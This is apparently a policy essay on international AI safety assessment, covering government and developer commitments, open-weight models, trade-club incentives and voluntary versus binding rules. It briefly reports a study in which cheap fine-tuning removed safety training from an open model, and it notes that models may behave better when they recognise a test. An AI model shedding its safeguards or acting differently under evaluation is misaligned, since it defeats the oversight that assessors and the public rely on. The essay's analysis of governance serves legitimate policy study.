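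The Trump administration has mostly kept to this position. Its June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but expressly rules out compulsory licences. Basu summarised the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The US administration has a serious argument for its position. American developers lead the field, and a rule that slowed them but not their Chinese competitors could end that lead without making anyone safer. But in June the administration cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models with a single letter, so it seems to object less to compulsion than to standing rules that would also limit its own discretion.

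The US government has taken part in some international talks. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, reports that the treasury secretary joined the Paris meeting and that the government has made tentative approaches to China about coordinating on AI, including a possible hotline. The two governments could use a hotline to warn each other about a dangerous incident, but it wouldn't give assessors access to a developer's site.

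### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, signed the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) of the AI Industry Alliance, a body with close ties to China's industry ministry. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangers before release, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety work. Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, but the Chinese commitments don't include setting thresholds at which a company would stop developing a model.

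Z.ai is the main link between the two groups. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, also signed an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute checked eight leading developers for *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) and found that Zhang was the only corporate leader among them who had signed. Z.ai still received a D− in the institute's safety index the following summer.

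Chinese developers already face compulsory checks at home. Since August 2023, any company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The checks concentrate on forbidden content, including political content, so a foreign government can learn little from a pass about the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons.

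Beijing's international proposals in 2026 were mostly about cooperation. Tanner and colleagues report that in July a research academy under the industry ministry launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and test resources. The same month, China's planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation that includes security governance. Neither these plans nor the Chinese-led AI cooperation organization, as described, would give foreign assessors access to Chinese developers. The offer to share tests is still worth accepting, because Chinese and Western assessors could run the same test on their own countries' models and compare results without crossing a border.

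### When the weights are already public

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their models, and so do some signatories of the Western texts, including Mistral AI. Publishing the weights makes any finding after release much less useful. Suppose a developer publishes a model on 1 March and 50,000 people download it. On 1 May an assessor finds that the model gives usable help with making a pathogen. If the model ran only on the developer's computers, the developer could block such requests the same day. With open weights, the developer can publish a safer version, but the 50,000 copies still work, and anyone who wants the dangerous version has no reason to replace it.

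Developers can't monitor the copies of open models that people download, and users can remove safeguards from them. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen and colleagues retrained one of Meta's open models for less than $200. The retrained model refused only about 1% of harmful requests.

Open weights make one part of an assessment easier, because any assessor in any country can test the model without an invitation, a visa or an export licence. But testing the model reveals nothing about the developer's security or the models it has kept for internal use.

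For an open model, the assessor therefore has to finish before the release, and should test the model after modifying it as an attacker might. OpenAI ran a similar test before publishing its open-weight model in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as they could in biology and cyberattacks, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

The definition of a frontier developer creates another gap. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, argues that safety requirements should cover only the few companies with the most capable models, and that most open models compete on cost, control and speed. He also expects open models to steadily approach today's frontier. If assessments covered only those few companies and open models improved as he expects, an open model could have the same dangerous abilities that led assessors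 to examine a leading model a year earlier, yet escape assessment because the leading models had since improved. The scheme should therefore also cover any model that passes a fixed level of dangerous capability, however far it is behind the best.

### Rewards for joining

In the *Financial Times* in July 2026, Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum that could attract outsiders by giving those that follow its rules access to AI models. The forum would also set safety standards, provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks, and supervise developers so that commercial pressure didn't push them into a dangerous race. *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”*, a Portuguese report by ECO, quotes the main points of the proposal.

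Access to the best models is a valuable reward, but less so when there are good alternatives. If a free Chinese model can do nearly everything a country needs, it gives up little by staying outside. Members would also need to trust that the United States wouldn't cut them off anyway. Altman's article appeared just after the government had lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models, so foreign customers had recently seen how quickly access could disappear.

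OpenAI's proposal of 21 September, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, asked much less of governments. It called on the United States to lead the development of technical standards, building on other countries' AI safety institutes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks the US to lead global standards for self-improving AI*, lists three possible subjects for the standards: how much of a company's AI research runs without people, which automated research should trigger immediate human review, and how companies should classify and report incidents. The standards would not be licences or approval requirements, and each government would decide whether to put them into law.

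Joining such an effort places almost no burden on a government, and for the same reason the proposal puts hardly any pressure on governments that stay out. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, OpenAI cites the collective action problem that arises when each country moves alone as one reason for common standards.

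OpenAI's November post proposed capability thresholds that no company would cross until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. This would protect a cautious developer from losing ground to competitors that accepted the same thresholds, but not to those that didn't. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had predicted in October that OpenAI would find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

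Governments could make testing a condition of selling in their markets, which would cover every developer that sells there, including those that have not signed up to the voluntary standard. This condition would be easier to defend under trade law if it followed an international standard, because the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade treats such rules more favourably than rules a country writes itself. A voluntary international standard could therefore be useful even to governments that intend to make it compulsory.

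### Climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus studied a similar problem in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Every country benefits when others cut their carbon emissions, so each has a reason to leave the cuts to others. Nordhaus proposed a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. He modelled 15 regions of the world, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide and tariffs from zero to 10%.

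Without a tariff, ambitious agreements collapsed because each region did better by leaving. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to get all or nearly all the regions to join and stay. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not achieve full participation. The penalty on outsiders has to grow with the cost of membership, so a club with a modest tariff can sustain only a fairly modest standard.

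For AI, the same reasoning gives a simple condition. A developer that considers only money will join when

c + g < t × s × R

A developer gains by joining if the sales it would lose by staying out exceed the cost of complying plus the profit it would give up to faster competitors. Suppose complying costs $40 million, the developer would give up another $60 million to competitors, it sells $5 billion a year worldwide, and outsiders lose 5% of their sales in member countries. If those countries account for 20% of the developer's sales, staying out costs it $50 million, which is less than the $100 million cost of joining, so it stays out. If they account for 60%, staying out costs $150 million and it joins. The turning point is 40%, so a club of small markets might attract no developers, while one that included the EU and a few other large economies might grow by itself.

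A country that bans a good AI model hurts its own users, so it may not carry out the threat. Nordhaus's tariff brings in revenue, so a country loses little by imposing it. A 5% levy on sales of unassessed models would be closer to his design and could pay for assessors. But customs officers can't stop a model that arrives over the internet, and a sales levy wouldn't cover weights that a developer gives away. Nordhaus also assumed that governments would change trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, which the United States and China seem unlikely to do for AI.

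Even a large AI club might achieve less than a climate club of the same size. If countries responsible for 90% of emissions halve them, the world gets most of the benefit of full participation, whereas one frontier developer in ten could still release a model that causes a disaster even if the other nine have excellent safeguards.

### Voluntary assessment first, or law first

Supporters of starting voluntarily can point out that METR's employee found weaknesses at Anthropic in March 2026 under a private arrangement, while the annual audits that Illinois law requires don't begin until 2028. Early assessments also show which tests work. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite the British institute's view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Writing today's tests into law could make developers spend years passing bad ones. Lawmakers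 can adopt better methods once assessors have them. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* compares shared standards among developers to the growth of building codes and fire standards. Lehane wants developers to begin now, with or without government support, and says that industry standards should complement mandatory rules, not replace them.

Critics argue that a voluntary scheme misses the developers that matter most and makes it easier for politicians to do nothing. A legislator who doesn't want to regulate can say that the companies have already agreed to audits. Promises also weaken under competition, and the Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had diluted or dropped their promises to pause. AI Central adds that if governments later turn the accord into law, its signatories will have written rules that suit their own organisations, while smaller and open-weight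 developers pay to catch up.

The September statement by 21 countries and the European Commission sets out the case for mandatory rules most fully. According to Stanciuc, it calls for compulsory testing before release and for qualified outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. It also asks UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when AI passes agreed levels of capability. The statement is itself soft law, however, and does not bind the governments that signed it. About 400 scientists also supported binding rules in a letter in October.

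The two sides are closer than they sound. Lehane writes that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments" and supports compulsory national requirements in the United States. The sides disagree about whether a voluntary scheme makes those requirements more or less likely.

### Voluntary rules that became law, and some that delayed it

In shipping, voluntary safety rules became law. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left a Belgian port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The inquiry blamed the company's management as well as the crew. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, issued voluntary guidelines on safety management in 1989 and developed them into a code in 1993. Governments then added the code to an existing treaty, which made it compulsory for passenger ships and tankers in 1998 and for most other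 cargo ships in 2002. Auditors now visit shipping companies' offices and ships, and port inspectors can detain a ship that lacks a certificate.

The shipping code became binding within about a decade because most maritime countries already belonged to the treaty and could inspect foreign ships in their own ports. No such treaty covers frontier AI. The EU's power to restrict models in its market is the closest equivalent to a port inspector's power to detain a ship.

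European car makers show how a voluntary promise can delay a law. In 1998 they promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, and the EU held off legislating. By 2008 the average had fallen only to about 154 grams. In 2009 the EU passed a law that set a limit of 130 grams for 2015 and fined companies that missed it. By 2015 the average was about 120 grams. These official figures exaggerate the improvement because cars increasingly did better in laboratory tests than on the road, much as AI models may behave better when they recognise a test.

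The promise probably set Europe back several years, but it was specific enough that people could see it fail. It set a numerical target and a deadline, officials published the results each year, and the European Commission had said it would legislate if the companies fell short.

Self-regulation worked less well for online privacy in the United States. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission found that only 20% of a random sample of websites that collected personal information even partly followed its four basic privacy principles. It concluded that self-regulation was not enough and asked Congress for a law. The next year a new chairman withdrew the request and chose to enforce existing law more actively. Twenty years later Congress had still not passed a general privacy law. Self-regulation was only one reason, but opponents could cite it as an argument against a law, and the industry faced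 no deadline.

Governments that support a voluntary AI standard should say at the start what would make them replace it. They could commit to introducing compulsory assessment if, by the end of 2028, any frontier developer selling in their markets had refused an assessment or left a severe finding unresolved for more than 180 days. This threat would be credible from the EU, which already has most of the powers it would need, and from American states that have passed AI laws, but it would be hard to believe from the White House at present.
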